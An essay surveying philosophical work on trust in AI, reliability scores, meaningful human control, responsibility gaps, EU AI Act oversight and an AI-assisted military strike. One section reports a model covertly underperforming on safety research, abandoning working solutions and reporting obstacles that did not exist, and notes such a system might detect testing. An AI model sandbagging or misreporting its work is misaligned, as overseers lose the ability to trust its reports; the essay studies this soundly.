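The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the philosopher Mark Ryan argue that people make a category mistake when they speak of trusting AI. A category mistake ascribes to something a property that things of its kind cannot have, such as a colour to a number. Bryson treats trust as a relationship between peers, in which one party believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do. She describes AI as a set of techniques for building software, and people are not its peers. Ryan argues that AI systems have no emotions and cannot bear responsibility for what they do, so they cannot be trusted in any sense that depends on goodwill or moral expectations. People can still predict that a system will perform, which Ryan calls reliance.

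The objection is also practical, because people who speak of trusting a system may blame it for failures that its makers should answer for, or see less need to monitor it. Official language may encourage this. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, points out that the European Commission's 2019 guidelines for "trustworthy AI" borrow a definition of trust that includes beliefs about benevolence and integrity. Someone who certifies a system as trustworthy in that sense seems to vouch for its benevolence and integrity as well as its error rate.

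Sanford Goldberg offers one way to keep the word "trust". On his view, as Nguyen reports it, when a phone fails its owner, she really feels betrayed by the company that made it. This concedes most of what Bryson and Ryan want, since the machine itself is no longer what she trusts. Nguyen doubts that it covers every case. A climber who is deciding whether to use an old rope wants to know about this rope, after years of wear, and the manufacturer's good intentions don't help much. A hospital could have the same doubt about a dosing system that worked well until the mix of patients changed. Nguyen adds that the makers of machine-learning systems often don't understand how those systems work, which limits how far trust in the makers can stand in for trust in the product. (Confidence in the makers, the system and the hospital's safeguards together would be broad trust.)

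Others, including Nguyen, defend less demanding notions of trust that machines can satisfy. *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) mentions another, which restricts trust in AI to its role as a source of knowledge. These notions avoid the objection because they do not require the features that Bryson and Ryan think machines lack. The two sides could therefore agree on every fact about a system and disagree only about whether to call a user's confidence in it "trust".

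Using either "trust" or "reliance" still has drawbacks. Dorsch and Deroy, who side with Bryson and Ryan, say that calling AI trustworthy when it isn't spreads misinformation. But a narrow definition of trust makes distrust harder to describe. Hawley distinguishes distrusting someone from merely not trusting them, and a nurse who suspects the dosing system of hiding its errors seems to distrust it. It is unclear how she could do so if trust doesn't apply to machines.

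Donati rejects both sides because she thinks each leaves out the moral dimension of dealing with AI. A surgical robot or a self-driving car makes decisions that can seriously harm people, so she thinks our relationship to it goes beyond the reliance we place on a shelf. High stakes alone don't establish this, since a badly built bridge can also kill people and drivers merely rely on it. Her better argument is that these systems choose between courses of action without supervision, which a bridge doesn't do. She leaves open what concept should replace trust and reliance.

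### Performance trust and moral trust

Some of the disagreement comes from treating trust as a single thing. In her later lectures, *Trust*, Baier says that trusting people involves believing in both their goodwill and their competence. The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman reached a similar division by studying how ordinary people use words related to trust. According to Wood, they found that these words fall into four groups, for being *reliable*, *capable*, *sincere* and *ethical*. The first two make up *performance trust* and the last two *moral trust*. People usually care about performance when they assess a machine, and about both performance and moral qualities when they assess a person.

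Wood applies the distinction to an AI system that selects targets for weapons. The system might earn performance trust by finding and hitting enemy vehicles almost every time, yet never check whether civilians are nearby. The laws of war often require an attacker to hold fire even when the weapon would hit. A second system that holds fire near civilians will strike less consistently, so scoring both systems on completed strikes will rank the more ethical one lower.

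Whether a system is trustworthy also depends on what people need from it. Wood suggests that a peacekeeping force could find a highly lethal drone untrustworthy, while an army fighting another army could find the same drone very trustworthy. A buyer therefore learns very little from a single "trustworthiness" rating that doesn't specify a task.

A triage system could show the same split. Suppose it accurately estimates every patient's chance of survival, in all conditions, and also recommends who should get the last intensive-care bed. Its designers have secretly made it favour patients whose insurers pay more, but it gives the doctor only medical reasons for its recommendations. She would be right to rely on its survival estimates but wrong to take its reasons as sincere, and she could never discover the problem by checking the estimates against patient outcomes.

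Malle and Ullman's categories describe what people look for, but not whether a machine can have it. Calling a system "ethical" may mean that it behaves as ethics requires, which people can test. Wood thinks that even a system whose workings nobody can see could earn this kind of trust by reliably showing restraint, though he admits that the word is awkward when applied to a machine. "Ethical" may also mean that the system acts *for* ethical reasons, which is much harder to establish. Wood is most doubtful about sincerity. Developers can program a system to give signs of sincerity, but he finds it unclear how an AI could be sincere at all.

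### The case for reliability alone

Dorsch and Deroy think people can work with AI without moral trust. They take trust to involve expecting someone to do the right thing for the right reasons, and they argue that today's AI cannot act for moral reasons. Following the philosopher Allan Gibbard, they hold that an agent follows a norm, rather than merely obeying a rule, only if it feels moved by the norm or understands it as a norm. Someone could dispute whether advanced systems still lack that understanding, but their main argument is that even a machine with moral understanding would not solve the user's problem.

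Dorsch and Deroy use the example of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child welfare staff decide whether to investigate a report of mistreatment. It gives each case a score out of 20. A high enough score makes an investigation mandatory, and otherwise a human screener decides. The risk is that she follows a wrong score or ignores a right one. Dorsch and Deroy imagine replacing the tool with a morally perfect person. The screener still would not know whether a given score was right, because a morally perfect person may not know which facts predict abuse. Emotions would not help much either. If the tool reported that fear lay behind a score of 15, the screener would still have to find out what there was to fear.

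Dorsch and Deroy propose giving her a second number, a *reliability score*, to help her judge how far to rely on the first. A score of 18 given with 80% confidence deserves more weight than the same score given with 20% confidence. The system could also give reasons for its score, such as a parent's recent drug charges, and show how its confidence would change without them. They cite experiments in which scores of this kind helped people decide when to rely on an AI system.

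The proposal needs one technical correction. Dorsch and Deroy offer the *F1 score* as a measure of a model's confidence, but an F1 score describes performance across a whole set of test cases. It combines precision *P*, the share of flagged cases that deserved a flag, with recall *R*, the share of deserving cases that the system flagged:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Suppose a tool flags 80 cases, 60 of them correctly, and misses another 40 that it should have flagged. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 score is about 0.67. The F1 score is the same for every family, so the screener cannot use it to decide which of today's scores to doubt. She needs a probability for each case, and it should be well calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the scores given with 80% confidence are right.

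Dorsch and Deroy restrict their claim to systems trained on data with a *ground truth*, a known right answer against which someone can check the output. Even the screening tool fits this condition imperfectly, because it predicts whether child welfare services will become involved with a family in the long term, not whether anyone is harming a child. From a perfect reliability score, the screener would learn how well the tool predicts involvement, but she would still have to judge what that implies about harm.

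They also explain that moral trust is useful between people when good character can make up for a missing track record. Someone might let a partner who has never cut hair before cut theirs, because the partner will at least be careful out of respect for their feelings. Dorsch and Deroy argue that an AI system need not lack a track record, since developers can test it on its task beforehand, and that using a system in situations it was not trained for would be bad engineering.

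This reply works for a screening tool that does one job, but it is much weaker for general-purpose AI agents, whose users give them unfamiliar tasks every day. Asking an agent to reorganise a company's files is more like the haircut than the screening score, because the user has no reliability score for that task in that company and would very much like to know whether the agent will admit it if it deletes something.

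### Handling AI as people handle dogs

Wood responds to unpredictability by arguing that people who work with opaque, autonomous systems in medicine or war should see themselves as *handlers*, like soldiers who work with combat dogs, and not as users of a tool. A handler can trust a dog without seeing into its mind, just as people trust one another without seeing into one another's minds. The handler's trust is based on familiarity with the dog. Wood notes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do.

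Wood argues that handlers must work to become familiar with an AI system, starting while developers train it. They should take part in the training, learn what data the system uses, and try to trick or break it so that they know how it fails. In the field, the handler should decide when it is safe to "take off the leash" and be responsible for the result. Afterwards, the handler should help technicians find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining. Wood compares buying a finished AI system to buying a trained dog, which won't obey a new owner at once, and argues that buyers shouldn't expect to use the system well immediately.

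Wood also lists ways the comparison with dogs fails. A dog's mistake usually stays with that dog, but networked AI systems can repeat one error across many machines. Handlers also have to watch for different signs, because dogs go wrong through fear or frenzy, while AI systems go wrong through bad data, faulty programming or enemy interference. Soldiers' attachment to robots is another problem. Wood cites a report of a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot, although robots are sent to spare soldiers such risks.

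The two proposals differ most on how people should regard the system. Wood wants handlers to view it as a teammate, whether or not it is an agent, because someone who thinks of it as a hammer will forget that it can act unexpectedly. Dorsch and Deroy think such humanlike descriptions lead to errors. They accept "quasi-partner" for a system that communicates its confidence, but the "quasi" matters to them. Wood's worry is reasonable, but warning handlers that the system is unpredictable might address it without asking them to adopt a belief that may be false.

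They also favour different evidence. Other people can check a reliability score, although it can be wrong. A handler's gut feeling is faster and may reflect patterns that nobody has thought to measure, but it is hard to audit, and Wood offers no experiment that compares handlers with ordinary users. His proposal suits an army, which could involve a few handlers in training a weapon, better than a hospital that buys access to a general-purpose model. The hospital's staff usually can't attend the model's training, and the supplier may replace the model just as they get used to it.

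### Reliability scores and candour

Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge that competence is independent of morality, since someone could be a perfectly competent liar. A case from November 2026 shows why this matters for their proposal. OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it, according to passages that the blog thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

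An ordinary reliability score could easily miss a failure like this. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model succeeds on 90% of most tasks but on only 60% of a certain kind, which makes up a twentieth of its work. Its overall success rate is

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.885.

A user who sees an overall score of 88.5% has little reason to suspect a drop on some kinds of task. Separate scores for each kind would show the drop, but only if someone already suspected which kinds to separate.

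Even an accurate success rate doesn't show whether a system reports its failures. Suppose two systems each complete 90 tasks out of 100, but one identifies the ten it did not finish and the other presents all 100 as finished. The first system's user knows which ten tasks to redo, while the second system's user has to check everything to find them. Confidence scores for individual tasks would help if they were low for the unfinished ones. However, if the system itself supplies those scores, the user is still relying on it to report honestly, which is what is in doubt.

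Dorsch and Deroy could answer that candour is one more thing to measure. Testers could give a system tasks whose outcome they can check independently, and record how many of its failures it discloses, without deciding whether it has a conscience. This answer works up to a point, because researchers who lose a week to a hidden failure are equally badly off whether the cause was excessive caution or a plan to deceive them. An OpenAI researcher quoted by thezvi also said that the company had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic.

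But a disclosure rate is harder to establish than an error rate. Testers need an independent record of what the system did, and sometimes evidence of what it could have done, because a system that quietly makes less effort may make no obvious errors. The system also must not recognise that it is being tested. On tasks unlike those tested, the user has to assume that the system will be as candid as before, much as people assume that an honest colleague will stay honest in a new job.

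Wood's handlers might notice some of what the scores don't show. OpenAI's researchers first saw the problem while working with the model, when it abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. Their familiarity with the model gave them reason to suspect it, but the company needed a controlled comparison of matched tasks to show that the framing of the task made a difference and to measure that difference.

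## What makes human control meaningful

OpenAI's researchers noticed their model's hidden failures because they knew how it usually worked and had time to run a controlled comparison. Many people who oversee AI systems have neither advantage. An organisation can put a person "in the loop" of a process without giving her control over anything that matters.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe several ways a person can have a role in a process without meaningfully controlling it. She may be able to change part of the process, but not the part that matters morally. She may have too little information or too few options, as when her whole job is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on. Or she may have enough of both but be unable to respond well under the circumstances, perhaps because she doesn't understand what the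 system can do.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use "pseudo-option" for an option that only seems to make a difference, such as pressing a broken stop button or raising objections in a workplace where nobody acts on them. They distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, such as a factory worker's option to halt a whole production line for no good reason. Time matters too, because an override available for only a split second may be gone before anyone can press the button.

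When the system fails, a person with no real control may still take the blame. Elish calls this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the energy of a crash, and a person in a moral crumple zone, as AIhub explains the metaphor, absorbs blame when an automated system fails. (Whether people do blame the nearest human is a question for experiments.)

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) describe an imaginary car that can normally complete a whole trip by itself, and its maker advertises it that way. The driver must still stay alert throughout and take over whenever the car signals, but the car doesn't check whether she is paying attention. If she looks up too late, the maker can point out that she was supposed to be watching. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that the responsibility assigned to a person should match her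 ability and authority to control the system.

AIhub adds that the metaphor covers only failures. On ordinary days, the same people quietly correct the system's errors, and the AI gets the credit. For example, if a nurse's corrections raise a dosing system's success rate from 90% to 95.6%, the hospital may credit the system with the full 95.6% and conclude that it no longer needs her.

### Guidance control

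The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners wanted humans to keep control of decisions to use lethal force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought policymakers and engineers lacked a detailed theory of what the phrase meant, so they built one from the philosophy of free will.

They start from *compatibilism*, the view that people can be morally responsible for their actions even if earlier causes fully explain those actions. On this view, responsibility depends on having the right kind of control. Compatibilism is useful for thinking about AI because it doesn't imply that human responsibility disappears whenever a machine makes part of a decision.

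The compatibilists John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call the right kind of control *guidance control*. A person has it over an action if the process that produces the action responds well enough to reasons and is the person's own. Suppose a man with agoraphobia sees someone in the street who needs help. He knows he should go out, and he could help without serious risk, but his phobia keeps him indoors. His own mind causes him to stay inside, but it isn't responding to a reason he accepts for going out.

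A process is someone's own if she has taken responsibility for it. She must see that her decisions affect the world and that other people may fairly react to her because of those effects. Behaviour produced by brainwashing can respond to reasons and still fail this test. A coin toss can pass it, because someone who knowingly settles an important matter that way is still responsible for the result.

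Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process by which people act. They apply Fischer and Ravizza's two requirements to the whole process, including the people, the software and the screens between them. Responsiveness to reasons becomes the *tracking* condition, and ownership becomes the *tracing* condition. Meaningful human control requires both conditions.

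### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, in which the mercury rises and falls with the temperature and not with the humidity.

The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a viewer watches Roger Federer come close to winning a Wimbledon final, goes to make coffee, and returns to see him serving for the match. She switches off the television, believing that he has won. Unknown to her, rain has stopped play and the broadcaster is showing last year's final, which Federer won. He later wins this year's match too. Her belief is true and well grounded, but she doesn't know that he has won, because she would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

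Tracking therefore depends on what would happen if things were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a military system that checks whether children are present at a target. It must report children if and only if they are there. It must also respond to the relevant people's moral reasons, changing its behaviour if those reasons change.

High accuracy is not enough for meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a classifier that learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies. It gave good results by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photos. Suppose a test set contains 100 wolves, 95 of them in snow, and 100 huskies, 5 of them in snow. A program that answers "wolf" whenever it detects snow, and "husky" otherwise, will get 190 of the 200 photos right, or 95%, but it will get every photo of a husky in snow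 wrong. A tester can find out whether the program tracks the animal by changing the animal while keeping the background, and then changing the background while keeping the animal.

No real system passes every such test, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a threshold of reliability that depends on the purpose. They also point out that tracking can depend on what the users know. A fuel gauge that always reads 10% too high tracks the fuel for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a new crew that doesn't. A hospital could similarly lose control of a system by replacing its staff, without changing the software.

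### Tracing

The tracing condition concerns people's understanding. A drunk driver may be unable to control her car when she hits someone, but she is still responsible if she chose to drink knowing she would drive. Her responsibility traces back to that choice. If somebody had secretly drugged her tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this reasoning to cases with several people and a machine. At least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also be in a position to understand that others may fairly hold her responsible for those effects.

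Splitting these two kinds of understanding between people is not enough. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits well but assume that its commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that they will have to answer for what it does but don't know its limits. The weapon is then outside meaningful human control, even if everyone means well and the group as a whole has all the necessary knowledge.

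The condition also creates duties before anything goes wrong. A pilot should check, or have someone check for him, that the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. He can't inspect everything, so he relies on engineers and mechanics, and his responsibility may pass to them if they have done their work badly. The designers should make such checks reasonably easy.

This account takes a middle position in the debate about weapons. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, argues that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda argues that careful targeting procedures before launch can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't require someone to be close to the action in time or space. But they doubt that following a procedure shows a commander understands the weapon. To understand it, she would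 have to judge, among other things, how accurate it is, whether it can obey the laws of war in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether her staff could switch it off in time.

### Whose reasons the system should track

The reasons that a system tracks can belong to designers, legislators or other people connected with the system, not just to its operator. For example, a self-driving car that keeps to the speed limit when its passenger is late may be tracking the legislators' reasons. It can be under meaningful human control even though the passenger can't make it go faster.

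Meaningful human control also doesn't guarantee good results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. In their view, this attack meets both conditions, because the weapon responds to her reasons, even though they are bad, and she is clearly to blame.

The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp disagrees about which reasons matter. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) reports his argument that a system must track *normative* reasons, which really do count for or against an action, and not just the *motivating* reasons that happen to move someone. On this reading, the unlawful attack would not be under meaningful human control, because the commander's aims don't justify it. That makes "meaningful human control" a better guide to whether a system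 is acceptable. But the commander planned the attack and got exactly what she wanted, so it is odd to say that she lacked the control that matters for responsibility.

AI agents raise a further problem because they take many small actions over a long time. Baum and colleagues use a distinction between *proximal* reasons, which concern the action at hand, and *distal* reasons, such as a person's long-term plans and job duties. They imagine a research leader whose AI agent handles her email and declines meetings. Each refusal makes sense by itself because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. Over a week, though, most refusals go to students who need supervision, since students tend to ask at short notice. The agent has tracked her proximal reasons but not her commitment to teaching, which is a distal reason.

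She would lose the benefit of having an agent if she approved every action, but if she reviewed only the overall pattern, she would discover mistakes after the students had lost their meetings. Baum and colleagues propose *anticipatory oversight* to supplement these methods. Before the agent starts, she writes down its purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards, she inspects what it did and revises the document.

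This is a more careful version of the hospital-bed arrangement in which the doctor sets a rule beforehand. It takes regular work, and Baum and colleagues concede it could become "oversight theatre", with well-kept records and little effect on the agent. They also hold that a written agenda achieves nothing if no available technique can make the agent follow it. In that case, they think people should delay using high-risk agents until such techniques exist.

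### The dispute over responsibility gaps

Meaningful human control is partly meant to prevent *responsibility gaps*, in which someone should be responsible for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Andreas Matthias introduced the problem in 2004. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's summary, he argued that responsibility requires both knowledge and control, but nobody can fully predict or control machines that keep learning. On this argument, society must either give up such machines or accept that no human is responsible for what they do.

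Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias identified only one of four gaps:

- A *culpability gap* arises when people cause harm by acting wrongly but all have legitimate excuses. A self-driving car might crash after its driver, its maker, several software suppliers and a regulator have all influenced its behaviour in ways that none of them could foresee.
- A *moral accountability gap* arises when people can't explain their own actions to one another, for example because they relied on opaque software.
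- A *public accountability gap* arises when citizens can't get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because a private contractor's system shaped the decision.
- An *active responsibility gap* arises when the people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

These gaps have different causes, so one remedy won't close them all. Software that explains its outputs could help a doctor talk to a patient, but it wouldn't make an engineer care about the patient's interests. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that the culpability gap existed before machine learning, because large bureaucracies and companies had already made it hard to say which of many people was to blame.

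In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue that responsibility gaps, understood as missing blame, don't exist. They define such a gap as a case where an artificial agent has done something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed for it. They explain apparent gaps in two ways. Sometimes everyone has a good excuse, so the harm was an accident and no blame is missing. In other cases, someone who lacked control when the harm occurred is indirectly to blame because they could have prevented it earlier, like a drunk driver.

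Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is a *control gap*. A machine such as a self-driving car can have great causal control over what happens without any *moral control*, the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. This mismatch exposes people to unacceptable risks, and they argue that there is a duty to close the gap. People could do so through meaningful human control, safety engineering or social control, or by making the machine a moral agent.

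Suppose a hospital decides to accept at most one seriously harmful dose in every 10,000. Its dosing system produces five, and the nurse catches three of them, so two reach patients, one more than the hospital accepts. The hospital has this control gap even in a month when nobody is harmed, and it can start closing the gap before deciding whom it would blame.

In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp proposes replacing the traditional concept of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones. An *epistemic responsibility gap* is a difficulty in finding out who is to blame. Hospital investigators might know that somebody corrupted the survival estimates, for example, but be unable to tell whether it was the supplier or the hospital's own data team. A *control misalignment* is a problem with how control is distributed. This might occur if the doctor officially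 chose the patient but the supplier's default settings effectively determined the choice. The two concepts cover much of what worried people about responsibility gaps without assuming that some blame belongs to nobody.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, also rejects the idea of a responsibility gap, but argues that responsibility is abundant. Baum, Kiener and their colleagues develop this view by distinguishing blame from *answerability*, which means being open to a legitimate demand for reasons. They hold that the research leader must answer to a student who lost supervision, even if the leader did nothing wrong. David Shoemaker objects that people can't be answerable for harms they had no opportunity to foresee. Kiener replies that the leader had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against harms of that type. The supplier may also be fully answerable, because one party's responsibility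 doesn't reduce another's.

Those who believe in culpability gaps must explain why blame is fitting when no human or machine meets the conditions for it. A grieving family's wish to blame someone doesn't show that anyone deserves blame.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks must deal with harms that result from many small lapses, each too minor to deserve much blame. Indirect blame also requires that someone could have known enough to act earlier, which becomes less plausible the further back one looks. Even if they are right about blame, their argument doesn't show that patients and citizens will get explanations. Kiener's view helps with explanations, but its defenders must say what an answer is worth when the person who owes it did everything right and can't say why the system failed. They also need a way to stop several answerable parties from each referring the family to another. Baum and colleagues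 consider this a manageable administrative problem.

The disagreement matters most after a harm has occurred. Before then, all these views give people reason to keep a system within limits that somebody understands and can enforce.

### When an overseer is morally responsible

Some overseers are clearly not responsible for what happens. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case of a person who monitors a delivery drone. To be morally responsible for a crash, she must understand why the drone crashes and how someone could have prevented it (the *epistemic condition*). She must also have caused the crash or contributed to it (the *causal condition*).

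Faas and colleagues note that these conditions can conflict with safety. A support system that blocks dangerous manoeuvres may prevent crashes, but it also gives the overseer less influence over the outcome. If it leaves her only one option and that option is wrong, she may become a scapegoat. In their experiment, participants with a single option felt less responsible for a crash, though feeling responsible is different from being responsible. They conclude that designers may remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains.

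Their analysis draws on Sterz and colleagues, who set out four conditions for effective oversight. *Causal power* means being able to change the system or its effects. *Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to recognize a risk and what would reduce it. *Self-control* means being able to choose an action and carry it out. An overseer may lose self-control because she is exhausted, or because the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risks while taking other people's interests into account.

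On this account, the first three conditions are enough for moral responsibility, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An overseer can therefore be fully responsible and still do harm. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly.

These conditions apply to one person in one job, while tracking and tracing apply to a whole arrangement of people and machines. A night nurse may know too little about a dosing system to be responsible for its hidden faults, even if the hospital's safety team has meaningful control of the system. In that case, the hospital should not describe her as the safeguard against those faults.

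### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into law. Providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 14(4) lists what overseers must be able to do, and Sterz and colleagues compare the list with their own conditions:

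| Part of Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | Related condition |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Epistemic access |
| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Epistemic access and self-control |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Epistemic access |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power and self-control |
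| (e) | Intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop | Causal power and self-control |

Fitting intentions have no direct equivalent in the list, since the law deals more with what people do than with why they do it. Sterz and colleagues find other weaknesses. The list covers the system's output but not its input, although an overseer who doesn't know what data went in may be unable to spot a bad result. It includes only one psychological bias and omits exhaustion and lack of motivation. The measures also apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so courts and standards bodies will have to decide how much oversight is enough in each case.

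A provider could also satisfy much of the list without ensuring tracking or tracing. An overseer might understand a bed-allocation system, interpret its rankings correctly and be able to reverse them, even though the rankings rest on a criterion the hospital would reject if asked. Article 14 would give her the means to intervene, but it doesn't specify whose moral reasons the system should follow.

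The list is harder to apply to AI agents, because an agent may take dozens of actions an hour. Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14, partly because the agent would hand control back to a person under conditions set in advance. They add that the law requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so whether an arrangement complies depends on the case.

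Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the stand-alone high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, but amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed this to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk AI built into products that have their own safety rules, the new date is 2 August 2028. The European Parliament (2026) explained that standards and support measures needed to be in place first.

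### Both conditions in the bed example

The case of the last intensive-care bed shows how tracking and tracing work together. Suppose the doctor has set the rule that the bed goes to the patient whose chance of survival it would raise most. The bed would raise patient A's chance from 40% to 80%, a gain of 40 percentage points, and patient B's from 10% to 40%, a gain of 30. The system correctly chooses A.

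One correct choice doesn't show that the system tracks the doctor's reason. It might choose A simply because A has the higher chance of survival with the bed. A tester could check by raising A's chance without the bed from 40% to 60% and changing nothing else. A's gain would fall to 20 points, so the system should switch to B. If it still chooses A, it is tracking the wrong criterion, like the classifier that relied on snow. The tester should also change details that ought not to matter, such as the patients' insurers, and check that the choice stays the same. The doctor could then change the rule to favour the worst-off patient and check whether the system applies the new rule.

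The tracing condition requires that somebody both understands the system and accepts that she may have to answer for its choices. Suppose the supplier's engineers know that the system's estimates are poor for patients with a rare lung disease, but assume that the doctor will notice. The doctor expects to answer to the families but doesn't know about the problem. The allocation then fails this condition for the same reason as the weapon whose programmers and commanders each had half of the necessary understanding.

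The doctor's presence when the system makes its choice is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting either condition. Under the rule arrangement, the allocation could meet both while she was asleep, provided that she had understood and tested the system. She could also sign every ranking herself under the advisory arrangement without meeting either condition.

### The Minab school strike

A real case from 2026 is much harder to assess because the main inquiry into it is unpublished. On 28 February, the first day of the US war with Iran, a US missile strike destroyed an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Counts of the dead vary. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150, including at least 123 children, while Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026)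 reports at least 168.

Most of what is known about the causes comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They told the Los Angeles Times that the strike followed a series of smaller failures, including outdated intelligence, rushed planning, cuts to the staff who protect civilians and too much reliance on AI. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Military planners were using Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence and helps to select and rank targets.

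People dispute how much of the fault lies with the AI. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* cites officials who said some military staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials have blamed humans who supplied stale data. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, and that the US has denied the mission's claims.

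Nobody outside the investigation can yet say exactly what the AI contributed or whether a person checked this target. The US commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said humans kept final authority over what to attack. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. But EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes that the unpublished inquiry leaves the AI's role unresolved.

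If the officials' account is right, the targeting process failed the tracking condition. The site had changed from a military facility to a school, but the target record had stayed the same, so the process would have produced this target whether the building held soldiers or children. The error seems to have started in the database, before Maven processed anything, and a person who approved the strike from the same record would have repeated it. So even if a person made the final decision, that would not show that the strike was under meaningful human control.

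It is less certain that tracing failed. Staff who expected Maven to catch old data, and a supplier who says this was never its job, resemble the programmers and commanders who each leave the crucial check to the other. But the public evidence doesn't rule out that one commander understood the limits of both the database and the software and accepted responsibility for the result.

An analyst apparently saw the changes years earlier, so the reported facts don't support the idea that nobody could have known. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would look for people who could have prevented the strike then or later, and it is still unclear who those people are. The lack of a public explanation also fits Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's public accountability gap, though the immediate obstacle here is an unreleased report rather than software that nobody can explain.

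## Human autonomy and the autonomy of systems

The word "autonomous" can describe both a weapon that selects and attacks targets without a person's involvement and a person who acts on values that are her own. Because these different properties share a name, people can easily imagine autonomy as a fixed quantity that humans lose whenever machines gain it. Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI*, cites a 1997 paper on automated vehicles that mentions a possible "transfer" of human autonomy to machines.

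Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, draws on the theory of guidance control to argue that human autonomy and the autonomy of systems are only superficially alike. A person's autonomy is a condition of being a moral agent, who can give reasons for her actions and answer to others for them, whereas a system's autonomy is a feature of how it operates. A dosing program that runs all night without staff has a lot of autonomy in this second sense, but it can't answer to a patient's family for what it does.

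### Levels of system autonomy

System autonomy comes in degrees. According to *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, researchers in human-robot interaction who define autonomy precisely have mostly treated it as a single scale of human involvement. Sheridan and Verplank's well-known scale has ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer acting without consulting anyone. But a single scale can't show which parts of a job the machine does.

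*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. A doctor might automate the first two and still choose who gets the last intensive-care bed. Another system might need a nurse to type in every measurement but allocate the bed itself, doing less of the work but taking the choice of patient away from the doctor.

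Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A nurse who used to set doses may now watch a system set them. Another limit of levels of automation is that they don't identify who is responsible for the outcome. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a paper in which the engineer David Kaber discusses this limit.

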